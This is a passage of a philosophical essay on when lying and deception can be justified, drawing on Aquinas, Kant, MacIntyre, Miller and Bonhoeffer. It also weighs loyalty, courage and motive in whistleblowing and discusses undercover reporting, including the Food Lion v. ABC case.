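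Aquinas gives the accountant a better defense than he gives the householder. Someone who makes a promise sincerely and later breaks it has not lied, and Aquinas excuses her if what she promised was clearly wrong or if circumstances have changed. The accountant could say that she signed before she knew of any danger. She would also have to say that this change matters to what she promised, since circumstances always change somehow.

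### Athanasius on the river

Christians who forbid all lies have often admired people who escaped danger without telling one. Chappell (1994), in *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints*, quotes the philosopher Peter Geach's version of a story about Saint Athanasius. He was rowing on a river when his persecutors came rowing the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

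Athanasius did not lie to the men, but he did deceive them, because he wanted them to conclude that Athanasius was somewhere else. The deception worked only because they did not recognise him. The householder would gain nothing by telling the murderer that his friend is not far away.

Kant once did something similar, as Alasdair MacIntyre (1994) recounts in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*. In 1794 the king of Prussia, Friedrich Wilhelm II, ordered him to stop distorting Christianity in his work. Kant promised, "as your Majesty's faithful subject", to give up lecturing and publishing on religion. He chose that phrase so that the promise would lapse when the king died, which people expected to happen soon. He thought it important not to say anything false, but he was willing to let the king's censors draw the wrong conclusion.

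Chappell doubts that this sort of evasion is in principle any better than lying. He writes a dialogue in which a boy named Philip slips out to watch a video, then asks the man looking after him to give Philip's parents the wrong impression without lying to them. Philip argues that a liar makes his hearers believe something false, whereas a deceiver lets them make their own mistake. The man replies that dislodging a rock onto a climber on purpose is quite different from doing so by accident, and that a deceiver misleads people on purpose.

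Philip then suggests that someone who deceives without lying is less determined to mislead than a liar, because he chooses a method less certain to work. The man answers with the example of a suitor who wants to marry a woman for her money. When she asks whether he loves her, a simple "yes" would sound feeble, so he covers her with kisses and says nothing. The kisses are more convincing than a lie and morally no better. The man concludes that anyone who forbids all lies should forbid all deception too.

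In a reply printed with the dialogue, Geach objected that Philip's arguments were not his and that Chappell had ignored Augustine and Aquinas. The suitor example does not count against Aquinas, who condemns false signs as well as false words, but it does refute the claim that a lie is always worse than any other deception.

It also makes it harder to defend Athanasius's answer just by pointing out that it was true. Mary's true remark about her former boyfriend's illness was not honest, since she used it to hide that she had seen him the night before. If Athanasius did nothing wrong, it is probably because the men were hunting him, and the householder can give the same reason for his lie.

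### MacIntyre's criticism of Mill and Kant

MacIntyre is an Aristotelian who draws heavily on Aquinas, but he thinks some lies are a duty. In his lectures he describes two traditions. In one, which includes Plato, Samuel Johnson and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, lies are wrong because they damage trust, and a few are permissible because they prevent something worse. In the other, which includes Aristotle, Augustine, Aquinas and Kant, a lie is an offence against truth itself. Anyone who learns to speak learns to assert only what is true, and a liar breaks this rule while relying on everyone else to follow it. Because Kant and Aquinas belong to the same tradition, the dispute about the murderer does not simply divide Kantians from virtue ethicists.

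MacIntyre wants to combine what is right in both traditions, and starts with Mill. Mill argued that lies weaken the trust on which civilization depends, but he allowed some lies that keep information from a wrongdoer or bad news from someone dangerously ill. If he meant that society cannot survive much lying, he was wrong. Social life continues even though people who kept diaries of their lies for the psychologist Bella DePaulo reported telling about two a day.

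MacIntyre finds a better argument in Mill's other writings, where Mill says that people discover what happiness is by debating it. This debate resembles science, in which nobody may falsify data even for a good cause. But the argument supports a stricter rule than Mill's. MacIntyre thinks that with some foresight we can usually keep bad news from the sick without lying. The remaining case is lying to wrongdoers, who have made themselves enemies of the community whose members owe one another the truth.

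MacIntyre thinks Kant's principles entail his ban on lying to the murderer, so anyone who rejects the ban has to reject one of the principles. Kant asks what binds a person simply as a rational being, so it makes no difference to his answer that the hunted man is the householder's friend.

One of MacIntyre's objections is that people with such principles depend on others to break them. The Quakers who governed Pennsylvania in the early eighteenth century refused to fight, but they were responsible for the settlers' safety, so they hired other men to fight for them. MacIntyre thinks people who refuse ever to lie similarly benefit from lies that protect their society. This is a fair criticism of anyone who pays others to do what she condemns, but it is weaker against someone who merely benefits from lies she would have forbidden.

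MacIntyre's other objection relies on two cases. In the Nazi-occupied Netherlands, a housewife took in her Jewish neighbour's child just before the neighbour was arrested, and promised to be a parent to the child. When a Nazi official asked whether all the children in her home were her own, she lied. In Massachusetts, a single mother shot dead a violent former lover who was about to kill her baby. MacIntyre cannot help judging that each woman would have failed in her duty to the child if she had acted otherwise. He admits that this judgment could be mere superstition unless he can find a principle to support it.

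### A rule for lying to aggressors

MacIntyre agrees with Kant that we should not just add exceptions to a rule against lying. He thinks a single principle has to forbid most lies and also require the housewife's. To find that principle, he asks why people need truthfulness in their relationships. We need others to tell us about our faults, we need honest criticism of the way we live together, and we need to keep our fantasies about ourselves in check. A liar gains power over the person she deceives, which corrupts the relationship. When an aggressor threatens the relationship from outside, somebody has a responsibility to defend it.

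MacIntyre's rule is to be completely truthful in all our relationships, and to lie only to aggressors, only to protect those relationships, and only when lying is the least harmful defence that will work. The Dutch housewife met these conditions. Killing the official would have brought terrible reprisals on the whole community, including the children, and a convincing lie did far less harm. Cardinal Newman recommended knocking the murderer down rather than lying to him, but under MacIntyre's rule the householder should lie if a blow would do more harm.

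Ewin and Tapper (2012), in *MacIntyre and Kovesi on the Nature of Moral Concepts*, find the phrase "truthful relationship" puzzling. It cannot just mean a relationship in which people tell the truth, because the housewife could have had such a relationship with the official. They also doubt that a rule can settle every case. For example, a finance minister who denies that he is about to devalue the currency is trying to prevent a rush to sell it, not to stop an attack. *Putting Truth To Practice* raises a related complaint, that MacIntyre's rule is too abstract in the same way as Kant's ethics.

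MacIntyre's rule also seems to give the wrong reason for the lie. The Massachusetts mother had to protect her baby's life, and he was too young to tell her the truth about anything. If a stranger runs into the householder's home a minute ahead of the murderer, the householder hardly has a relationship with him, but lying to the murderer seems just as justified. MacIntyre could reply that we owe respect to anyone with whom we might have a relationship. That would cover the stranger, but it would make the relationship much less important to the argument.

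MacIntyre's rule may be too strict about lying to people who are not aggressors. Suppose a talkative friend asks the housewife whether the new child is hers. The friend means no harm, but she might repeat the answer to someone who does. The housewife can try to change the subject, but if that would give the child away, the rule seems to forbid her from lying to protect the child.

MacIntyre hoped to avoid weighing truthfulness against a life, because he could not see what scale anyone would use. But his own rule requires the housewife to compare the harm of a lie with the harm of a killing. If she can do that, it is unclear why she could not also weigh a lie against the loss of the child.

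### Is the lie dishonest?

One could defend the householder by arguing either that his lie is not dishonest or that it is dishonest but another virtue justifies it. MacIntyre is closer to the first view, since he thinks the housewife upheld the same thing that truthful people uphold in ordinary life.

Ewin and Tapper deny this. They follow the philosopher Julius Kovesi, who thought that "murder" is a complete moral concept because calling a killing murder already implies that it is wrong. He thought "lying" is incomplete, so we need to know more before we judge. Kovesi invented the word "savingdeceit" for deceptions that save an innocent person from a killer, such as telling the killer that his victim is elsewhere, disguising the victim as an old woman or pushing a wardrobe in front of the victim's door. He did not count these as lying. Ewin and Tapper say the Dutch housewife was not dishonest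 because she did nothing unjust.

A new word cannot settle the question by itself, since a swindler could invent one for lies that save his business. Kovesi's word seems reasonable because the killer is acting unjustly and the person who deceives him is not. Aquinas could agree with this and still say that the housewife lied and was wrong to do so.

Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, thinks the lie is dishonest but right. According to The Honesty Project, which he led, his central idea is that an honest person reliably does not intentionally distort the facts as she sees them. Someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is therefore honest but mistaken. In an interview with Miller's Book Review, *Can We Be Honest* (2026), he describes a husband who spends the evening at a bar with friends and then goes home with another woman. If his wife asks what he did and he mentions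 only the bar, he is being dishonest, although what he says is true. If he gives the same answer to a casual acquaintance at work, he is not being dishonest, because the rest is none of the acquaintance's business.

On this account, the householder can keep his friend's whereabouts from the murderer without being dishonest, but he is dishonest if he says his friend is not there. Miller thinks he should say it anyway, because compassion outweighs honesty when innocent lives are at stake. He reads the story of the midwives as showing that God leaves some room for dishonest behaviour, whereas Aquinas thought God rewarded only their good motives. Miller is much stricter about small lies. A husband who hates his wife's new outfit should normally find a tactful way to tell her, partly because a lie may lead her to stop trusting him about more important things.

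Saying that compassion outweighs honesty does not explain why it does so in the householder's case but not when a wife asks about her clothes. Judging that takes practical wisdom. The judgment isn't difficult in these two cases, because a death is far worse than a disappointing remark about an outfit. But someone deciding whether to hide a frightening diagnosis from a patient would get little help from being told to weigh compassion against honesty.

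### Regret

Ewin and Tapper say that a person who lies to save a life may regret having to lie, but should not regret the lie itself. Similarly, a surgeon might regret that her patient needed an operation without regretting that she operated. On Miller's view, the householder has done something that honesty counts against, so he has some reason to regret the lie as well as the situation. He might only resolve to look harder for an alternative to lying next time, and need not owe the murderer an apology.

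The difference is easier to see with the talkative friend. On Miller's view, if the housewife lied to her to protect the child, she was dishonest to someone who had done nothing wrong, and after the war she should explain why. If the lie was not dishonest, the housewife might still explain herself out of affection, but it is harder to see why the friend would be entitled to an explanation.

Some Catholic writers take a position between Miller's and Aquinas's. *On the Ethics of Lying* (Coyle 2025) discusses Stewart Clem's view that lying to Nazis looking for a hidden family is a venial sin, regrettable but forgivable. Clem thinks the householder can't avoid sinning, because silence would betray the family. Coyle, who defends the ban on lying, replies that all sins are forgivable and that we should not do things we call regrettable. The second point doesn't always hold, since amputating a leg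 is regrettable and a physician sometimes has to do it. But Coyle is right that "forgivable" is a poor description of the lie. A householder who did what he should have done has nothing to be forgiven for, so if he needs forgiveness, Clem has to explain what else he should have done.

### Habit

Aristotle held that people become what they practise, so even a justified lie might make the liar less honest. Santa Clara University's *Truth and Consequences* describes the philosopher Sissela Bok's worry that even the smallest lies tend to spread and corrupt the person who tells them. MacIntyre mentions factory managers under communism who reported inflated production figures for so long that they stopped acknowledging the difference between the figures and reality. Even after the regimes had fallen and there was nobody left to deceive, they went on deceiving out of habit.

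If the householder's lie is not dishonest, telling it is no more practice in dishonesty than fighting off an attacker is practice in bullying. That is a comfort to someone who hides refugees for years and has to lie every week. But if she is sure that her lies to officials are not dishonest, she may be slow to notice when she starts lying to officials who threaten nobody.

Miller's view gives her more reason to be careful, because she remains reluctant to lie even when she thinks she must. But she may become so reluctant that she hesitates at the door and the official notices. Practice might make her better at lying without making her dishonest, provided she does not come to enjoy it. Aristotle distinguished the man who lies for gain from the man who enjoys lying itself, and a woman who lies to protect a child need not be either.

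## Loyalty, courage and motive in the person who reveals wrongdoing

When the householder lies to the murderer, loyalty, justice and courage all favour the same act, because he takes a risk to save a friend who is innocent. Justice to the customers favours the accountant warning them, but her colleagues will probably call her disloyal. She needs courage to go ahead anyway, and practical wisdom to judge how much weight her colleagues' complaint deserves.

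Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) found signs of this conflict in experiments. People induced to endorse fairness said they were more willing to report wrongdoing than people induced to endorse loyalty. When asked to describe a real incident they had witnessed, people who had reported it said fairness had influenced them more than loyalty, and those who had kept quiet said the opposite. Some of those who kept quiet may have cited loyalty because it sounds better than fear.

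### Can anyone be loyal to a company?

The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that employees owe their companies no loyalty, so a whistleblower has none to betray. As Corvino (2002) explains in *Loyalty in business?*, Duska reasoned that people can properly be loyal only where a relationship requires them to make sacrifices and expect nothing back, and that working for a company does not require this. Duska also thought that loyalty has to be mutual. According to a research summary by the database publisher EBSCO, he held that it cannot be mutual at work because the employer is interested only in profit. The accountant's firm, for example, might dismiss her in a bad year even if she had worked many evenings for it.

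Corvino replies that Duska's phrase "relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward" can be read narrowly or broadly, and that a different premise of Duska's argument is false on each reading. If the phrase covers only relationships like a parent's with a small child, the first premise is false, because friends expect something back from each other and can still be loyal. If it covers any relationship in which people sometimes do more than they have to without asking for a return, the second premise is false, because many jobs are like that.

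Even if Duska is right about companies, the accountant can still be loyal to her colleagues. One of them may have trained her, and another may do her work when her child is ill. They may lose their jobs if she goes to the newspaper, so Duska's argument removes only part of the conflict.

### Loyalty that requires exposure

Corvino rejects Duska's argument but agrees with him that loyalty does not conflict with the duty to blow the whistle. The philosopher Robert Larmer also holds that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer.

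One way to defend this view is to distinguish what someone wants from what is good for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines loyalty as a disposition to stick with an attachment one values for its own sake, even when protecting the other party's interests or well-being requires sacrifice. A loyal friend may take the car keys from a drunk man who wants to drive home. Similarly, an accountant who tells the board about a hidden danger may save the firm from ruin, although her managers want her to keep quiet.

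This defence is much less convincing once she goes to the newspaper, because publication may bankrupt the firm. She could say that honesty is good for a firm, but this firm would hardly benefit if it went bankrupt. She would be more candid if she admitted that she has put the customers' safety above her loyalty.

In *Martial Virtues and Whistle-Blowing*, Stanar (2021) distinguishes a soldier's loyalty to his comrades from his loyalty to his profession and to his nation. He argues that loyalty to comrades depends on the other two, so a soldier no longer owes his comrades silence if they betray their profession and their nation.

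Stanar reports that most of his cadets call a hypothetical colleague who blows the whistle disloyal, but none has ever said this of Joe Darby, the American sergeant who reported the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Stanar concludes that cadets know what is right but that loyalty to their own group interferes. Perhaps they object only to disloyalty to their own army. Even so, they cannot consistently hold both opinions, because if it is wrong to report one's comrades for torture, it was wrong in Darby's unit too.

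Stanar's argument relies on the claim that covering up crimes is never in a nation's long-term interest. This is probably false, since some cover-ups succeed and the nation may be better off for them. Darby had a better reason to speak, which was that the prisoners had a claim not to be tortured, whether or not America gained by it. This is a reason of justice and does not depend on loyalty. *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty* (Uys and Senekal, 2008) holds that people can be loyal only to people or groups, not to principles. If so, it does not help to describe Darby as loyal to justice. He was just to people to whom he owed no loyalty, as the accountant is when she warns customers she has never met.

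The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, tells them in its guidance that their duty to protect patients "overrides personal and professional loyalties" (quoted in MDDUS's *Don't turn a blind eye*). The guidance doesn't redefine loyalty, so a doctor may still feel that she has let a colleague down by reporting him, even though she was right to do it. Her loyalty also gives her a reason to speak to him first, if patients will be safe in the meantime.

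### Courage

Stanar also distinguishes physical courage from moral courage, the ability to face social disapproval for doing what one believes is one's duty. Some soldiers find it easier to risk being shot than to risk their comrades' contempt. Close-knit units tend to have more physical courage and less moral courage, so the training that makes soldiers brave in battle may also make them afraid to report a crime.

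Besides contempt, whistleblowers may face job loss and psychological harm. *Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) cites interviews by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe. About two thirds of the whistleblowers they interviewed had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. People often foresee such consequences. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) counts the prospect of retaliation as a deterrent in 13 of its 30 cases and lists another 12 as unclear.

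For Aristotle, courage lies between cowardice and rashness. An accountant who finds records of wrongdoing at her firm might rashly send its whole archive to a newspaper that evening, or out of cowardice keep looking for more proof until she retires. This kind of cowardice looks like caution, even to her. She could test for it by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough and seeing whether she acts when she has it.

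### Whistleblowing in hospitals

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, raised concerns about children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s. With Thomas Faunce and Justin Oakley, he later argued that whistleblowing should be central to medical ethics. Teachers of medical ethics often say they want to form a doctor's character and conscience. Bolsin, Faunce and Oakley point out that a doctor who makes a reasonable complaint, in good faith and in the public interest, is acting on that kind of conscience. Yet writers on medical virtue had paid little attention to such doctors.

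They examine the influence of a guild mentality, in which doctors put their relationships with one another ahead of patients' safety. The Hippocratic Oath required a doctor to be loyal to his teachers, and doctors gradually extended this loyalty to their colleagues.

The proposed remedy is for trainees to use portable computers to report on their own work. This is very Aristotelian, because it treats openness as something people acquire by practice. A doctor who has recorded her own mistakes for years may also be slower to see a report of a colleague's mistakes as a betrayal. But the argument covers only complaints made in good faith. If a rival reports a dangerous surgeon out of malice, the patients need that report just as much.

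In *Whistle-blowers*, Wiisak, Suhonen and Leino-Kilpi (2022) studied the courage of nurses in Finland who would report wrongdoing. They invited 30,000 members of a nurses' association to watch a short video and say how they would act. In the video, two nurses visit an elderly patient with a memory disorder, and one of them slips a packet of the patient's medicine into her pocket. Of the 1,461 people who returned the questionnaire, 706 described what they would do. The researchers analysed the responses of the 454 who had noticed the theft and said they would report it.

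These nurses rated their own moral courage highly, at 8.55 out of 10 on a single overall question and 4.34 out of 5 on a 21-item scale. Nearly all (98%) would have reported the theft within their organisation. Nurses who found it easier to raise a problem for discussion tended to score higher for courage (a correlation of 0.47). Managers scored higher than other employees.

The results do not show that courage makes nurses more likely to report. To find that out, the researchers would have had to compare these 454 nurses with nurses who would have kept quiet, whom they left out. Volunteers may also differ from other nurses, and only about 5% of those invited returned the questionnaire. (Wiisak and colleagues give a response rate of 31%, but this is the share of returned questionnaires that they analysed.)

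A more basic problem is that the nurses were describing themselves. Few people call themselves cowards, and reporting a thief in a video carries no risk. Wiisak and colleagues acknowledge that people may give answers that make them look good, and they cite earlier research suggesting that only about half of healthcare professionals who see wrongdoing report it. Managers may have scored high because they are braver than other nurses, or because they have less to fear and so need less courage to speak.

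People who stay silent about wrongdoing may lack not only courage but also the belief that they can prevent harm. *Facilitating and motivating factors for reporting reprehensible conduct in care* describes a survey of nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the Netherlands. Those who cared more about ethical treatment were more willing to report colleagues, but this effect appeared only among the third who felt most able to prevent harm. If this is right, a hospital could get more reports by acting on the ones it receives, even if its staff became no braver.

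### Conscience, reward and revenge

Three accountants might find the same records and give the same pages to the same newspaper. One acts from conscience, because customers are in danger. Another wants the money the newspaper has offered for the story. The third wants revenge on a manager who passed her over for promotion.

Some writers think motive decides whether whistleblowing is acceptable. *Whistleblowing and Organizational Ethics*, a text for nurses, says that a whistleblower must act for the right moral reason. Bouville asks in reply whether, if you saved someone's life out of greed or revenge, that person should tell you never to do it again.

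For Kant, all three accountants may have acted rightly, but only the one who acted from conscience did something with moral worth. John Stuart Mill also thought that motive has no bearing on whether an act is right. Van Zyl (2009) notes in *Accidental Rightness* that, for Mill, someone who saves a drowning person does right even if he hopes to be paid, and his motive affects only his worth as an agent. Kant and Mill therefore agree about whether the act is right, but Kant uses the motive to judge the act's moral worth, while Mill uses it to judge the agent. Suppose the vengeful accountant is normally kind and has lost her temper for once. If motives matter only as evidence of character, her revenge counts for little beside years of kindness. A Kantian can think well of her in general and still deny that this act had moral worth.

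Slote disagrees with both, holding that an act from malice is not even morally acceptable. He describes a prosecutor who, out of malice, convicts a man he believes to be guilty. Slote says that the prosecutor acts wrongly although he does his duty. Van Zyl gives an example that makes this odd-sounding claim more attractive. Joe, a doctor, is annoyed when a man at the next table chokes on a chicken bone, and saves him only because it will impress the other diners. If we say that Joe acted rightly, we seem to be praising him for something that turned out well by luck, since he would have kept eating if nobody had been watching.

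Van Zyl thinks much of this disagreement is about words. When Kantians call an act right, they mean the person was obliged or permitted to do it. When Slote and Hursthouse call an act right, they often mean it was admirable. It can be true both that Joe did what he should have done and that there was nothing admirable about it. The same goes for the vengeful accountant.

But the difference is more than verbal if Slote means that the prosecutor should not have gone ahead. The prosecutor could perhaps pass the case to a colleague who bears the defendant no malice. The vengeful accountant may have nobody to pass the records to. She should send the records anyway, because customers may be hurt if she waits until she has forgiven her manager.

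Van Zyl adds that an account of admirable motives leaves out what we owe to particular people. If a man lies to his partner about having HIV, she can complain not only that he is selfish but also that he has wronged her. If the accountant owes the customers a warning, they can likewise complain that her silence wrongs them. She gives them what she owes by warning them, whatever her motive. Ross thought the same of a man who pays a debt only because he fears the law.

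Motives matter more in practice than in this example, because they affect what people do. The vengeful accountant will be tempted to include the pages about her manager's drinking and leave out anything in his favour. If the newspaper pays more for a bigger scandal, the greedy accountant gains by waiting while customers keep using the product. Even the conscientious accountant may be so sure of her cause that she forgets to check the figures. All three would do well to show the records to someone who does not share their motive.

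People also judge a disclosure by the motive they suspect. Kellogg Insight (2024) describes experiments in which participants read about someone who could report either a friend at work or a coworker he disliked. When he reported the coworker he disliked, participants wondered whether he just wanted to hurt that person, and they no longer thought reporting was morally better than silence. Judging the report this way is a mistake if it is true and important. It also gives managers an incentive to answer an accusation by looking for a grudge.

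Real motives are usually mixed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* finds that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it studied appeared to have acted at least partly from moral motives. This figure may be too high, since whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as principled, but a person can easily be both angry with her manager and worried about the customers. A Kantian might judge how much credit she deserves by asking whether she would have reported the wrongdoing if she had liked him.

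### Mark Whitacre

Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American food-processing company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), helped the FBI expose price-fixing there. He also embezzled from ADM and lied systematically to his employer, his colleagues and the FBI, according to *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report (Digest Summary)* (Sanders, 2013). Sanders is summarising an article by the ethicist Scott Paeth, who thinks that whistleblowing can be an admirable act by a morally ambiguous person.

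Whitacre's embezzlement does not count against his exposure of the price-fixing. Price-fixing makes customers pay more than they would if the companies competed, and the customers' claim to have it stopped was no weaker because the man who reported it was dishonest. The exposure does not excuse the embezzlement either, because ADM's wrongs against its customers did not entitle Whitacre to its money.

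His lies, too, must be judged separately. He had to hide what he was doing from his colleagues to help the FBI, so whether he wronged them by hiding it depends on whether an investigator may deceive the people he is investigating. Lying to the FBI was different, because its agents were trying to stop the price-fixing. Lying to hide his own theft did nothing to expose ADM, and it gave the company's lawyers a reason to say that nobody should believe him.

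Paeth interprets the case using the work of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who joined a conspiracy to kill Hitler. In an essay he wrote in prison, Bonhoeffer imagines a teacher who asks a boy in front of the class whether his father often comes home drunk. It is true, but the boy denies it. Hauerwas (2003), in *Bonhoeffer on Truth and Politics*, quotes Bonhoeffer's judgment that the lie "contains more truth" than an honest answer would have, and that the teacher is to blame for it.

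Bonhoeffer reasons that what we say expresses a relationship as well as a fact. If the boy had answered honestly, he would have accepted the false premise that a teacher may question him about his family in public. Ad Fontes' *On Lying* explains that, for Bonhoeffer, a truthful speaker has to get the facts right and also consider who is asking, with what authority, and where he himself stands. Bonhoeffer called Kant's answer about the murderer "grotesque" because the murderer has no right to ask. Hauerwas denies that this view lets people adjust the truth to suit themselves, since Bonhoeffer insisted that a lie is "something objective".

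By this standard, Whitacre's false statements to the FBI were plainly lies, because the agents were entitled to ask what he had been doing and he had agreed to work with them. So Bonhoeffer's essay might help to justify some of what Whitacre told his colleagues, but it does not excuse him altogether.

The essay leaves much unsettled, however. Suppose the boy's father beats him when drunk, and the teacher asks about it in private. Now she has a good reason to ask, and the boy's denial protects only his father. To distinguish this case from Bonhoeffer's, we need to know what teachers may ask and why. Constant had the same difficulty when he said that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it.

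Paeth concludes that whistleblowers tell the truth in Bonhoeffer's sense to the degree that they bear the consequences of speaking out for the sake of people who would otherwise suffer. It is reasonable to ask whom a whistleblower was trying to serve. It is stranger to make the truth of what she does depend on how much she suffers for it, because someone the law fully protects from reprisal has told the public just as much. Whitacre's case also shows that a whistleblower may suffer for other reasons, since any punishment he earned by stealing was not for telling the truth.

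His case is also a reason not to admire nerve for its own sake. He needed nerve both to inform on his colleagues and to steal from the company while the FBI was investigating it.

### Heroes and duties

Bouville, a materials scientist, thinks writers on professional ethics make incompatible claims about whistleblowers. Engineers' codes of conduct put the public's safety first, and textbooks infer that an engineer who discovers a serious danger must report it. Other writers call whistleblowers heroes, or even "saints of secular culture". But Bouville argues that a hero does more than her duty, so nobody can be a hero for reporting a danger if reporting it is a duty.

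He also doubts that the people who assert this duty would accept it themselves. Anyone with a house could sell it, send the money to starving people and save more lives than a whistleblower does. Hardly anyone does this, so he thinks it dishonest to say that others must ruin themselves whenever they could save lives.

Textbooks often soften the duty to report wrongdoing by letting other duties, such as a duty to one's family, override it. Bouville calls this bad faith. In his view, the employee does not want to lose her career but presents this wish as a duty, because morality does not let her count her own interests. He would prefer her to admit that she is making a choice.

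His claim about heroes is too strong. We admire a firefighter who goes into a burning building even if it is her duty, because most people would find it very hard. Kant would go further, since he holds that a person earns moral credit by acting from duty. So the accountant could be obliged to speak and still deserve great praise for it.

The comparison with selling one's house is better, but it fits some whistleblowers more closely than others. The accountant did not cause the famine, but if her own figures helped to hide the safety failures, staying silent means continuing to take part in a wrong, which is harder to excuse than failing to give everything away. The comparison is much closer for an employee who discovers a danger by chance and would lose her home by reporting it.

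Bouville is also too quick to dismiss duties to one's family. An accountant whose disabled son depends on her salary does have a duty to him, and it is not a disguise for ambition. She might ask whether she would still keep quiet if she had inherited enough to support him. If she would, Bouville's accusation of ambition is fair.

Bouville's complaint about the demand for pure motives is more persuasive. Some writers hold that a reward, or even the hope of one, compromises the whistleblower's act. Bouville replies that rewards may lead more people to report dangers, and that it is perverse to let strangers die so that the few who do speak can be saints. Rewards may also tempt people to exaggerate, but the remedy is to check their reports before paying them.

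He compares codes that require whistleblowing to generals who order soldiers to their deaths without sacrificing anything themselves. One whistleblower he mentions put his own legal costs at more than $130,000. A professional body that requires its members to report dangers could at least help pay their lawyers.

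## Lying in order to investigate: how far the murderer case carries over

Defenders of undercover investigations often appeal to cases like the householder's. If he may lie to save his friend, they argue, a reporter may lie to expose a company that endangers its customers. But the householder's lie is unusually easy to accept. He knows what the murderer intends, the danger is immediate, and the murderer forces him to answer. He has no other way to help, he tells a single lie, and he deceives only the murderer.

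### From the householder to the reporter

Suppose the householder only suspects the caller, because a neighbour has described a man like him. The caller may be the friend's brother, bringing news of an illness in the family. Korsgaard permits lies to deceivers, and the brother is not one. But the householder can act only on what he believes, and lying to the brother would waste his afternoon, while telling a murderer the truth might get the friend killed. A person with practical wisdom might lie on quite a weak suspicion, so Hursthouse could still call the lie right. Swanton probably could not if the caller was the brother, because the lie would have protected nobody.

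If the murder is a month away, the householder has time to call the police. Cholbi treats the lie as a defence against attack, but that description fits less well when the attack is weeks away. For Korsgaard, the duty to help may make the lie obligatory in an emergency, so delay weakens the obligation to lie more than the permission. Delay matters less when the danger is continuous, as when a shop sells spoiled meat that could make somebody ill on any day.

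The case changes most when nobody forces the householder to speak. He might go to the suspect's house, give a false name and take a job as a gardener to look for evidence. In his lectures, Kant allowed people to lie as a weapon of defence when silence could not save them, but the householder could have stayed at home. McCarty's argument about trap questions does not help him either, since the suspect would question him only because he applied for the job. Nor does Shiffrin's argument, which covers false answers but not elaborate stories. Korsgaard's permission to counteract a deceiver's plans might still apply if the suspect is hiding his plans, although she developed it for people whom a deceiver approaches.

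Now suppose there are honest ways to stop the murder. Perhaps the police would search the house, or a former gardener would give evidence. McCarty allows no more lying than necessary, and MacIntyre allows a lie only if it is the least harmful defence that will work, so neither would still allow lying. A virtuous person would try an honest method first unless it was too slow.

Some investigators have no honest alternative. In 1859 Mortimer Thompson of the *New York Tribune* wanted to report on a slave auction in Savannah, Georgia. *An Overview of Undercover Investigations in Journalism and Political Activism* recounts that he would not have been welcome as a reporter, so he walked about with a pencil and a catalogue and let people take him for a buyer. He deceived them, though he may not have had to lie.

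The gardener has to tell many lies. He invents a previous employer, then a reason nobody can reach that employer, then a childhood to talk about over lunch. Each lie needs its own justification, and he tells the later ones mostly to keep the earlier ones from being discovered.

The gardener also lies to the cook, who knows nothing about any murder. Korsgaard's permission does not cover these lies, because the cook neither deceives nor threatens anyone. MacIntyre's does not cover them either, since he allows lies only to aggressors. Hursthouse and Miller could still defend the lies if enough depended on them, but the gardener would owe the cook an explanation afterwards. An undercover reporter investigating a company's unsafe products is in the same position as the gardener.

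### The Food Lion case

In early 1992 producers of *PrimeTime Live*, on the American network ABC, heard that Food Lion supermarkets were mixing out-of-date beef with fresh beef, bleaching meat that smelled and putting new dates on unsold products. Two reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, applied for jobs there using false identities, references and work histories. According to *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999), the Fourth Circuit's opinion in the federal appeal, Barnett worked at a deli counter in South Carolina for two weeks and Dale wrapped meat in North Carolina for one.

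They carried hidden cameras and microphones into the meat-cutting room, the employees' break room and a manager's office, and recorded about 45 hours of film. The programme, broadcast that November, appeared to show employees redating fish, grinding expired beef with fresh, and covering old chicken in barbecue sauce to hide the smell.

Food Lion sued ABC over its reporters' methods. It did not sue for defamation, because it would have had to prove that ABC knowingly or recklessly broadcast something false. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Landmark Food Lion case*, the jury returned its verdict against ABC in December 1996, and damages were awarded the following month. The trial judge then reduced the award, and the appeal court cut it to two dollars.

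| Claim | Jury's award | After the trial judge's reduction | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: compensation | $1,400 | $1,400 | $0 |
| Fraud: punitive damages | $5,545,750 | $315,000 | $0 |
| Disloyalty | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Trespass | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The jury also awarded $1,500 for unfair trade practices, but Food Lion had to choose between this and the compensation for fraud. The appeal court rejected the trade claim too, because the law exists mainly to protect consumers and the reporters' deception had not harmed consumers.

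Nobody disputed that the reporters had knowingly lied. To win on fraud, Food Lion also had to show that it had lost something by reasonably relying on the lies, and two of the three appeal judges held that it had not. It had spent money on hiring and training the reporters, who soon left, but its application form said that either side could end the employment at any time. It had paid them wages because they did the work, and Dale's supervisor said she would "make a good meat wrapper". The third judge, Niemeyer, disagreed because he thought that anyone who applies for a job implies that she wants it and might stay, whereas the reporters had come only to collect damaging film.

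The reporters, Dale and Barnett, lost on loyalty because they had worked for ABC against Food Lion while Food Lion was paying them. They lost on trespass because they had filmed secretly in areas closed to the public, which went beyond what Food Lion had let them in to do. The court thought that lying on a job application does not in itself make someone a trespasser, just as a restaurant critic who hides her identity does not trespass by sitting down to eat.

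Food Lion also sought compensation for lost sales and a lower share price. The court refused because awarding it would have let the company recover for damage to its reputation without proving what a defamation claim requires.

These rulings do not settle whether the reporters acted rightly. The two-dollar award does not make their wrong trivial, since Food Lion had conceded that it could not put a figure on what the disloyalty cost it. The ruling on fraud does not excuse the lies, because for Kant, too, a lie can be immoral without legally wronging anyone. Under the humanity formula, a manager could complain even if Dale was the best meat wrapper he had ever hired, because he could not agree to a deception he did not know about. The finding of disloyalty does not show that she acted wrongly either, since the court did not have to decide whether the broadcast was true or whether customers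 needed to see it.

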